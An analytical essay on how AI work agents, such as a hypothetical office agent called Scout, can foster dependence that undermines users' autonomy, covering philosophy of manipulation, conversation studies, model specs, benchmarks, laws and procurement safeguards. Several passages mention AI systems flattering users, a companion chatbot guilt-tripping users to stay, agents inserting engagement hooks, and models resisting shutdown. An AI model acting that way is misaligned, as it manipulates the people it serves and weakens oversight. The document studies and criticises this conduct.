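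The argument gets stronger as models improve, because a person's checking can eventually add more mistakes than it removes. Suppose Scout improves until it makes one mistake in 1,000 drafts. Helen still catches half its mistakes, but she misreads two correct drafts in every 1,000 and introduces a mistake into each. If she checks all 1,000, she removes half a mistake on average and adds two. With these invented numbers, she should stop checking once Scout makes fewer than about 4 mistakes in 1,000 drafts.

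The argument works for a particular skill if the tool is reliable, a fallback exists, and nobody needs the skill to supervise the tool.

| Skill | Is the tool reliable? | What if it fails? | Is the skill needed to supervise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long division | Almost always | Use another calculator | No, a rough estimate will do |
| Reading a city map | Usually | Follow signs or ask someone | Seldom |
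| Wording a payment reminder | Usually, for a good model | Reuse an old letter | No, Helen only has to read it |
| Knowing which customers are in trouble | Unclear | Nobody else may know | Yes |

Helen can safely stop wording reminders herself, but she still needs to know her customers. If she loses touch with the accounts, she will accept a well-written draft from Scout that threatens a loyal customer whose payment is late for the first time in ten years. A loss of skill can therefore lead directly to overreliance.

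Lee and colleagues recall a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described long before chatbots. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people the exceptions, but routine work is how people get the practice they need to deal with exceptions. A very reliable agent gives its user even less practice at handling failures, but it also fails less often. A firm might reasonably accept one bad letter every few years in return for thousands of good ones. That would be less reasonable for payments or legal threats, where one mistake can cost more than the agent saved.

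Laura Stash's distinction between cognitive and identity dependency concerns a loss that this kind of calculation leaves out. In her interview with Barry, she said that organizations might gain speed but lose "judgment, institutional knowledge, and independent thinking". That is an executive's opinion, not a research finding. The experiments above give some support to her worry that people let AI reason for them, but none tested whether professionals come to define themselves through the tool. The board-game players overrated their unaided play after a short session with AI, which is very different from losing a professional identity.

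## When habit-forming design undermines a user's autonomy

Helen can stop writing her own payment reminders without losing any control over her life. Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean the capacity to make decisions that are meaningfully one's own. The amount of time a product saves her or takes up doesn't by itself show whether it weakens that capacity.

Design might undermine autonomy by influencing people in ways they don't notice, by feeding desires they would rather not have, or by treating their impulses as a guide to what they want. Three products Helen uses show where these ideas lead to the same conclusion and where they don't. Her video app plays the next video automatically. Jonas, the character in her companion app, pleads with her to stay when she says good night. Scout saves her an hour a day, and after a year she can't do her job without it.

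### Influence that people don't notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking herself why she acted as she did. Manipulation differs from persuasion, which offers her reasons she can weigh, and from coercion, which openly leaves her only one sensible option.

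Autoplay is a borderline case of manipulation. It resembles a cafeteria putting healthy food at eye level, which Susser and colleagues call plausibly manipulative because it relies on a bias and is meant to go unnoticed. Helen can see the next video start, but she may not realize how much longer the default keeps her watching. Autoplay would be more clearly manipulative if the company used her data to find the evenings when she was too tired to stop and saved its most gripping videos for them.

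On this account, open guilt-tripping like Jonas's "Please don't go" is usually a failed attempt at manipulation, because Helen can recognize it and allow for it. The hint at something left unsaid, which worked best in the farewell study, is a better candidate for manipulation. Manipulation also has to be intentional. If the pleading emerged from training and nobody at the company asked for it, it is hard to say who manipulated her, at least until someone there notices that it prolongs conversations and decides to keep it.

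Scout doesn't manipulate Helen by openly doing useful work. Susser and colleagues observe that people stop noticing a familiar tool, which makes hidden influence easier, and a background agent is easier to overlook than most tools. Even then, Scout manipulates her only if someone uses that inattention to steer her.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, deny that manipulation always undermines people's autonomy. They imagine Cordula, who uses a self-improvement app that keeps prompting her to examine her goals. She ends up fully endorsing how she lives, including her decision to drop several old friends and train for a triathlon, yet the app still seems to have too much power over her. The example is debatable, because Susser and colleagues could reply that the app didn't manipulate Cordula, who knew what it was for. Klenk and Hancock argue more convincingly that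 anyone who says a technology has reduced people's autonomy needs evidence about those people, and can't infer it from the definition of manipulation.

### Desires that people would rather not have

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in caring about which of their desires move them to act. For example, Helen may want to watch another video but also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called the second kind of want, about which desires to act on, a second-order volition.

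Frankfurt's examples were drug addicts, described in Pomona College's notes for a philosophy course. The unwilling addict takes the drug although he wants a different desire to move him, so his will is not free. The "wanton" addict never considers which desire should win. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. He would take the drug whatever he thought about it, so his will isn't free either, but Frankfurt held that he takes it freely because he "has made his will his own" (quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare). Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control, but differ in whether their actions express who they are.

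On this view, the same design can be a problem for one user and harmless for another. If Helen wishes she could stop after one video but watches five, she resembles the unwilling addict, while her sister might watch the same five gladly. Similarly, a user who has resolved to get more sleep has reason to complain when her AI companion says it will miss her, but a user who values the companion and likes hearing this does not.

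Helen doesn't crave Scout, and she is glad to rely on it. She can't give it up because reminders would go unsent without it, not because of a desire she disowns. Frankfurt's theory concerns the will, so it doesn't help much with a person who is stuck only for practical reasons.

But her gladness may not settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin argued in his early work that endorsing one's motives isn't enough for autonomy if other people have shaped that endorsement so decisively that it no longer counts as one's own choice. People also unconsciously alter their preferences in light of their options, as Colburn (2011) describes in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. If Helen decides only after losing touch with her customers that knowing them never mattered much, her contentment is weak evidence that she chose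 well.

### Impulses that companies mistake for preferences

A company can misjudge what its users want even if it sincerely wants to please them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

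In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and her welfare is what the reflective side cares about. Each video is worth *v* to her on average while she still wants to watch, and it takes time that would otherwise be worth *W*. After each video there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, there is a probability *p* that the video she has just watched tempts her into another, which is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". On average:

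- videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)
- net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *W* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so Helen would choose to watch five videos on average. The company then makes its videos more tempting without making them any better.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Of which unwanted | Net benefit to Helen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
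| 50% | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 83.3% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 (she stays away, since a visit would cost her 4) |

Helen's viewing doubles as her benefit falls to zero. A company that judged its success by viewing time would think the app was improving until she deleted it. This can happen without any habit forming, because in this model, unlike in the habit-stock model of social media use, past viewing doesn't change what she wants now.

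More use isn't always bad in this model. If the more tempting videos are also better, viewing and benefit can rise together for a while. The company can't tell from viewing time alone whether this is happening, so it would need other evidence, such as asking people how long they had wanted to stay.

Autoplay raises *p* because it gives Helen's reflective side fewer chances to step in. It does the most harm when the videos are already hard to resist. Jonas's pleading has a similar effect, and a company that took the extra messages as proof of enjoyment would repeat the mistake of refilling the chips.

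The model fits Scout poorly because Helen can think carefully before handing over her work. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn that people may also use a product longer because it takes longer to give them what they came for, as when it offers a series of instructional videos though one short video would do. Scout's activity count would likewise rise if it needed three attempts at each reminder.

The model also treats *W*, the value of the alternative, as fixed, but Helen's alternative to Scout gets worse as she forgets how to manage without it. In the switch-off example, stopping after a year leaves her 45 reminders worse off in the first week, compared with 20 if she could still work as she did before Scout. Scout itself is no better than before. A company that measured how much customers would miss its product could mistake their growing dependence for an improvement in the product.

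### Where the verdicts differ

| Case | Hidden influence | Desires she would reject | Impulses mistaken for preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | Plausibly wrong, if she doesn't notice its effect | Wrong if she wishes she could stop | Wrong if it adds viewing she doesn't value |
| Jonas's plea | Mostly not, because it is open | Wrong if she wants to leave and can't bring herself to | Wrong if the company reads a longer chat as a better one |
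| Scout | Not wrong if it works openly | Not wrong if she is glad to rely on it | Mostly doesn't apply |

Critics of the leaked plan therefore need a different argument if they want to call daily dependence a threat to autonomy. All three accounts concern how someone comes to use a product, but Helen's difficulty would come later, if she changed her mind.

Dworkin's later work suits this case better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that autonomy requires "some ability both to alter one's preferences and to make them effective" in action. Helen can decide she wants to know her customers again. But if acting on that decision means weeks of failing at her job, she has lost part of the ability Dworkin describes, even though nobody tricked her and she never used Scout compulsively.

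### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for threats to autonomy in real use of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, so that people didn't have to read them.

The researchers consider someone disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They could rarely tell from transcripts what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

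| Category | What happens | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot supports false or unfounded beliefs | It confirms that a government plot is targeting the user |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | She trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions and actions that express her values | She lets it decide for her in many areas of life |

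Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and the other two kinds each occurred in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message the chatbot drafted and then expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

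In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to undermine users' autonomy got a higher share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of regret after acting on the chatbot's advice or accepting its moral judgment. Users can mark down a harm only if they have noticed it, which may explain the difference.

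This doesn't establish that training on such ratings would make the problem worse. The researchers also had a reward model choose among 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't change the rate of such replies much.

Transcripts are a poor record of harm. The study probably underestimates actual harm, because someone who regrets a message the next day may never tell the chatbot. But a person who asks for a breakup message and sends it word for word may have said exactly what she meant. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone over time.

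The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Small errors matter because the harms are so rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 1,000 as showing severe reality distortion, those mistakes alone would exceed the reported rate.

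Scout would be even harder to study this way. Sharma and colleagues' definition covers actions taken on a person's behalf, so it would include a legal threat that Scout sent to a loyal customer whom Helen would have spared. But if Scout sent it overnight as part of a recurring job, there might be no conversation to classify. Their severe category for dependence describes users who say they can't get through the day without the chatbot. Helen could be just as dependent on Scout without ever telling it.

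### Choice and control at work

Helen can delete the video app and Jonas from her own phone, but her employer buys and configures Scout. In a statement that Simons reproduced, Microsoft promised that "people" would have "clear choice and control in how they engage", but it didn't distinguish between the customer who pays for Scout and the employee who uses it.

Employers made most of the choices in the June release, since they had to enroll and opt in before any employee could download Scout. Employees had a real choice about whether to install it.

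Helen could lose any real choice about using Scout even if the software stayed the same. Suppose her colleagues adopt it and her manager raises everyone's target from 40 reminders a week to 60. Nobody has ordered her to use Scout, but she can't meet the target without it. By Susser and colleagues' definitions, this is closer to coercion than manipulation, because the pressure is open and leaves her one sensible option. If she agrees to use Scout because she fears for her job, her agreement is weak evidence that she wants it.

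A user's control is limited in the same way. Microsoft says its always-on agents act within the permissions "you and your organization set". Helen can decide what Scout does within her employer's limits, but she can't override them. She also can't decide whether a colleague's agent reads the emails she sends that colleague.

Employers often require people to use particular software, and they are entitled to choose their tools, so an employee's lack of choice isn't automatically an injustice. But that lack of choice does make Microsoft's promise misleading about her position. Microsoft can give her an off switch, but it can't guarantee that she can use it without consequences, because her employer sets the targets.

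Software can also pressure workers less openly. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber reminded drivers who tried to leave the app how close they were to an earnings goal, instead of ordering them to work longer. They acknowledge that many drivers probably see through this. An employer could use a work agent similarly, for instance by having it tell Helen at half past five that she is two reminders short of her best week. Nothing published suggests that Scout does this.

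### Whether people may choose dependence

A defender of Scout could say that Helen would be foolish to refuse it. Saving an hour a day gives her 230 hours over a working year of 46 weeks. If she has a one in ten chance each year of losing Scout, and would then need 100 hours to recover, her expected loss is 10 hours a year, far less than the 230 she saves. Economists have long taken such choices seriously. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published a theory of rational addiction, in which people consider how their present consumption will affect what they want later.

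This is a good argument if Helen gets the 230 hours. If her firm fills them with more accounts, it gains the time while she bears much of the risk of being unable to do her job. She would also need to know how large that risk was when she started. How hard it is to leave depends partly on what Microsoft lets her export, which Microsoft could change after she has committed herself. A team that privately aims at daily dependence withholds useful information from her, since she might have kept her own list of who owes what if she had known.

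The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Millions of people like these products, and it can be condescending to tell them that their enjoyment threatens their autonomy. Frankfurt's theory and Kleinberg's model both give priority to what a person wants on reflection, but that reflective judgment can be wrong. The notes from Pomona College raise the question of whether someone might be freer acting on a desire she disapproves of. This may be true of a woman who is ashamed of watching silly videos because of her strict upbringing. Her wish to watch them might deserve more respect than her wish to stop.

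Sharma and colleagues avoid some of this by not treating all deference as harmful. They accept that adults sometimes choose to let others direct them, and that someone with GPS loses nothing important by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see her situation accurately, judge what matters to her or act on that judgment. For Helen, this again applies to her knowledge of her customers, not her skill at wording reminders.

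The remedies can also be paternalistic. Susser and colleagues argue that well-meant manipulation still harms people, because it leaves them unable to understand why they act as they do. If Microsoft secretly made Scout less helpful so that Helen stayed in practice, it would be manipulating her for her own good. It could instead show her which accounts she hasn't looked at for months, offer to let her handle them herself for a week, and accept a no.

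## Design rules, tests and laws against engagement-driven assistants

Scout will offer Helen a week of handling her own accounts only if somebody wants it to. A developer could write this behavior into the rules for the underlying model, researchers could test for it, a law could penalize the opposite, and Helen's employer could ask for it before buying. Most existing checks deal with chatbots that manipulate people or take up their time, and few would catch a work agent that openly helps people until they can't manage without it.

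### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Its clearest commitment on engagement is that OpenAI intends to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" (OpenAI's post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, March 2026).

This rule allows long conversations that help someone, and OpenAI decides which ones do. OpenAI also describes the commitment as being about its intent in training, which people can't measure directly. A researcher could show that ChatGPT prolongs conversations, but would need OpenAI's training objectives and test results to show that the company rewarded it for doing so. Time on site is also the wrong measure for an agent like Scout, because Helen looks at it less each month while relying on it more.

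OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argued that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The "red-line principles" are unchanged. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these included a promise not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy".

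The October version also covers conflicts between what people want now and what they would want on reflection. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone really wants. In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision.

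Suppose Helen tells an agent to send a letter threatening legal action against a customer who has paid on time for ten years. Under this guidance, the agent should point out the customer's record, perhaps suggest waiting until Monday, and send the letter if she still wants it sent. This gives her a chance to reflect while leaving the decision to her.

The guidance helps less with dependence that builds slowly. If Helen asks the agent to take over her list of who owes what, she would probably endorse that request on reflection, and the next one too. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Helen's list is a difficult case because her request is sensible and the harm appears a year later.

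OpenAI also added rules on memory, which matter more for an agent than for a chatbot that starts afresh each time. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a model shouldn't use a detail just because it has it, or turn a one-time request into a lasting preference. In one example, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks the user first when the payee's bank details have changed. Users should also never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization.

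These are good rules for using a memory, but they don't give Helen a way to take it to a rival. OpenAI says the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and it counts memory as a product feature. A right to export the memory would have to come from a contract or a law.

The Spec also may not bind Microsoft much if Scout ran on an OpenAI model. Microsoft would then be what OpenAI calls a developer, a customer that builds its own product on the model. Developers can't override the Spec's firmest rules, but *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. OpenAI said in the 2025 version that it gave developers so much freedom because it trusted that those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users would be "less competitive in an open market", which is reasonable only if users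 can easily leave.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models deals with reliance more directly. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills needs a different kind of help. By this standard, an agent could write all of Helen's reminders but should be more careful about replacing her knowledge of her customers. But it would need to know that she valued that knowledge, and she might not think to mention it.

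Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI models in September. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document that focuses on human control over superintelligence and is meant to guide model development from 2027 on. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the draft forbids the models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. Microsoft has opened it to public consultation.

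The code came three months after Scout's launch and would apply to Scout's successor only if that product used one of Microsoft's own models. The reported rules also address agents that resist shutdown, which is a different problem from dependence. Helen's firm could rely on an agent too heavily to shut it down, even if the agent never resisted. Microsoft's older guidance on overreliance doesn't cover this dependence either, because it concerns people who accept wrong answers.

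### How far models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec, and gave several reasons in its March post. Training can lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach the wrong thing, or miss unusual situations, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. The flattering GPT-4o update was an example of training that taught the wrong thing.

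With that post, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a few examples of each. By OpenAI's own measurements, its newer models comply better than its older ones. The company believes most of this improvement is real, though a small part comes from judging older models by rules written after their release.

This is more than most companies publish, but OpenAI wrote the rules and the test and interpreted the results. A few examples per rule can show that a model has learned what the company wants, but they provide much less evidence of how it behaves with millions of people. The March results also don't cover the defaults on human agency that OpenAI added in October.

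For Claude, the closest public equivalent is Sharma and colleagues' study of real conversations, but the researchers didn't grade Claude's answers against the constitution.

### What benchmarks can detect

Two benchmarks address these problems more directly. DarkBench tests models for manipulative design, and HumanAgencyBench tests whether they support users' agency. Both mostly work by sending a model a message and having another language model grade the reply.

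DarkBench tests chatbots for six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that get people to do things they didn't intend. The six include flattery, pushing the developer's own products, and encouraging attachment to keep users coming back. In a typical test for attachment, a lonely person asks the chatbot to be a friend. Promising lasting friendship counts against the model, but it can reply kindly without penalty if it is clear about what a chatbot can offer.

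The original DarkBench study found large differences between models. "Sneaking", or quietly changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it, was the most common pattern, and sycophancy was the least common. Other researchers have found a lot of sycophancy, so the low figure is surprising and suggests that results depend heavily on how the test prompts are written.

HumanAgencyBench grades whether an assistant asks for clarification, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning, keeps social boundaries, and avoids manipulating the user's values. For example, if a user says she wants to understand cash-flow forecasts and asks for help with one, an assistant would lose points on encouraging learning for simply handing her a finished forecast.

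In the original study, support for agency was low to moderate across the models. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, an important weakness that a single "agency" score would have hidden. More encouragement to learn isn't always better, since a lesson in writing reminders would get in Helen's way if she wants 40 of them sent by noon.

Both sets of results are out of date because developers have replaced the models tested. Newer benchmarks such as SPINE use longer conversations, which catch some of what single-message tests miss.

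A short test can easily miss a rare behavior. Suppose an agent adds an unnecessary hook, such as a vague hint about an invoice, to one message in 200. If *f* is how often it does this and *n* is the number of test prompts, the chance that the test never sees a hook is:

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If an assistant puts a hook in 0.5% of its messages, a test with 100 prompts has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of missing the behavior. Yet a user who gets 40 messages a day over 230 working days would receive about 46 hooks in a year. Testing with 1,000 prompts would cut the chance of missing the behavior to less than 1%.

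More prompts wouldn't help with dependence, because it can result from replies that are all perfectly good. Suppose Helen makes four requests over a year:

| Month | What Helen asks Scout to do | Who could take the job back the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft the reminders | Helen or the colleague who covers her vacations |
| 4 | Send routine reminders every Monday | Helen, and the colleague with some help |
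| 8 | Keep the list of who owes what | Helen, from an old list |
| 12 | Decide which customers to chase first | Nobody |

Scout would pass a one-turn test because it did what she asked each time. The growing dependence appears in the right-hand column, which describes the firm rather than Scout's answers.

Researchers could get closer by simulating a year of work, with a language model playing Helen, and checking whether the agent pushes for more tasks, keeps clear instructions for each one, or warns her when nobody else can do a job. This would test the agent's conduct but not its effect on people, because a simulated Helen doesn't get out of practice. Measuring that effect would require a switch-off test with real teams, which Microsoft and its larger customers are better placed to run than any university.

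### Which laws would reach a work agent

Legislators have mostly written rules for products that people use at home. The table covers the laws and proposals most relevant to an agent like Scout.

| Law | What it targets | Who enforces it | Would it reach Scout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Harmed users, who can sue | Probably not, because it exempts bots used only for business operations |
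| New York's AI companion law | Companion chatbots | The state's attorney general | Probably not, because it exempts tools sold mainly for efficiency |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms, including social media | The European Commission, for the largest platforms | No, because Scout doesn't publish users' posts |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (planned) | Manipulative and addictive design in consumer products | Depends on the final law | Mostly not, if it protects only consumers |
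| EU AI Act | Among much else, AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions | Mainly national authorities | Yes, but useful work done openly isn't manipulation |
| EU Data Act | Among other things, obstacles to switching cloud services | National authorities | Probably, for the cloud version |

California's SB 243 requires companion-chatbot operators to tell users they are talking to software if they might otherwise think it was a person. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. An earlier draft would have made operators take steps to keep chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that provision. The law therefore deals more with disclosure and crises than with the features that keep people talking.

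Scout has a memory, like companion chatbots, but SB 243 is about chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, and Scout isn't sold for that purpose. If Microsoft gave Scout a personality that employees confided in, the exemption would be easier to dispute.

The European Commission has used the Digital Services Act against addictive design on social media. It reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalized recommendations. TikTok can reply before any final decision. The planned Digital Fairness Act would extend consumer protection to more kinds of product, but a consumer law is an awkward way to protect employees who use an assistant at work, because Microsoft's customer is their employer.

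The AI Act's ban on manipulation also applies at work. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort someone's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover an agent that lied about an overdue invoice to keep Helen at her desk, if the harm were serious enough. It would not cover making Scout so useful that she forgets how to manage without it, for much the same reason that this isn't manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it.

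Of these laws, the Data Act fits the problem best. It requires cloud providers to help their customers, including businesses, move to another service with their data. Autopilot runs in the cloud, so the law could help a European firm that wanted to leave. But it may be unclear whether everything an agent has learned about its user counts as the customer's data. A file that no other agent can read might also satisfy the law, but it would be less likely to help Helen.

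### Negligence suits and evidence of intent

American courts have gone further than legislators on addictive design. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers argued that the companies had designed their products negligently, which let them avoid basing the case on other people's posts. American law largely shields platforms from liability for such posts. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court can overturn it.

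The same approach would be much harder against Scout. The plaintiff in Los Angeles claimed personal injury, while the most likely harm from a work agent is financial, such as lost sales or a month of unsent reminders. American courts generally don't award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases, so Helen's firm would probably have to rely on its contract with Microsoft. Helen, who has no such contract, might have a claim if compulsive use damaged her health, but she would need to show that Scout's design caused it.

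Internal documents matter in such cases because they can show what a company knew and wanted. Zbyněk Sopuch told Barry that if Scout caused harm, a strategy labeled "make people addicted" would become "an exhibit" in any regulatory inquiry. He is probably right. A plaintiff can win a negligence case without proving intent, but a document showing that the designers expected people to become dependent helps prove that the harm was foreseeable. Intent matters more for punitive damages, which in California require evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

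Microsoft would have difficulty excluding the plan as evidence in an American court by calling it the work of two employees. Federal rules of evidence usually allow an employee's statements about matters within their job to be used against the employer, and Shahine was in charge of the product.

The plan would still prove only part of a case. A lawyer would have to connect the heading to a feature Microsoft built, the feature to someone's use of Scout, and that use to an injury. Microsoft could argue that "addicted" was slang. A court could order Microsoft to hand over the rest of the plan, the usage data behind "already happening organically", and the team's later messages. Those records could help either side and would be much more informative than the extracts Koebler and Maiberg published.

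Nadella's message would also help both sides, because it shows that he rejected the goal but knew about the concern by June 4. If the team kept choosing features because they created daily dependence, Microsoft could no longer say that its leaders were unaware of the risk.

Press coverage of the leak doesn't report any action by regulators. The British investigation of Microsoft's office software began before the leak and concerns competition. The AI-generated OECD entry on Scout records a potential harm, not a regulator's finding. It lists consumers as the affected group and "Citizen/customer service" as Scout's function, neither of which fits an agent for office workers, so a lawyer would be unwise to rely on it.

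### What an organization can demand before it buys

An employer can refuse to buy Scout, or buy it on conditions, without having to prove negligence. This is probably the most useful check on a work agent, because the employer can see how much work gets done and decide what happens when the agent is off.

The first condition should be to judge the agent by finished work, not daily use. Suppose Helen's firm pays 15 cents a task. In March, Scout runs 300 tasks and produces 240 correct reminders, at a cost of $45, or about 19 cents each. In April, it runs 400 tasks to produce the same number, which raises the bill to $60, or 25 cents each. Activity has grown by a third with no benefit to the firm. A contract that set a maximum price per correct reminder would make the supplier bear the extra cost.

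The firm would need its own count of correct reminders. According to Barry, Scout's actions leave records that customers can inspect in Purview, Microsoft's compliance software. Those records show what the agent did, but someone should check a sample against the customers' accounts to find out whether the reminders were correct.

Several other conditions would make the agent easier to leave:

- **Exportable memory and automations.** The supplier should provide them in a documented format, and the firm should try loading them into another agent before it signs. A promise to export data is worth little if nobody has tested the file.
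- **A register of jobs.** For every recurring task, the firm should have a short description of what the agent does, who used to do it, and who would take it back.
- **Control over interruptions.** Employees should be able to limit alerts in advance, including those about unfinished work after hours.
- **Notice of changes.** The supplier should warn the firm before it changes what the agent remembers, what it charges for, or what customers can export.

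The firm should also promise its staff that it won't rank them by how much they use Scout or raise everyone's targets as soon as the tool arrives. Helen would be under less pressure if the firm measured the team's finished work, however people do it.

Periods without the agent are the most demanding condition, and firms can easily overdo them. In the earlier example, Helen sent 60 reminders a week with Scout and 40 before she had it. If she switched it off for one week every quarter and worked at her old rate, she would send 80 fewer reminders a year. If she never practiced and then lost Scout, she would send 40 fewer reminders during her recovery than if she had stayed in practice. Full weeks without Scout would therefore be worth it only if the firm expected to lose Scout at least twice a year.

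One practice day every quarter would mean only 16 fewer reminders a year. If that were enough to keep Helen in practice, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of losing Scout in a given year was above 40%. This calculation includes only reminders, but Helen could also spend the day calling customers and updating the list of who owes what, which would keep up the knowledge she needs to supervise Scout. She might also discover a job that everyone had forgotten Scout was doing.

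Large customers can negotiate terms like these, but Helen's building firm probably can't get Microsoft to change a contract. It can still set a spending limit, keep copies of its skills, maintain the register, and refuse to hand over any job that nobody else knows how to do. Laura Stash also advises customers to write their rules against data leaks for agents that act continuously, since many existing rules assume that a person starts each action. Small firms could negotiate more of these terms through a trade association or their license reseller, which deals with Microsoft for many customers at once.
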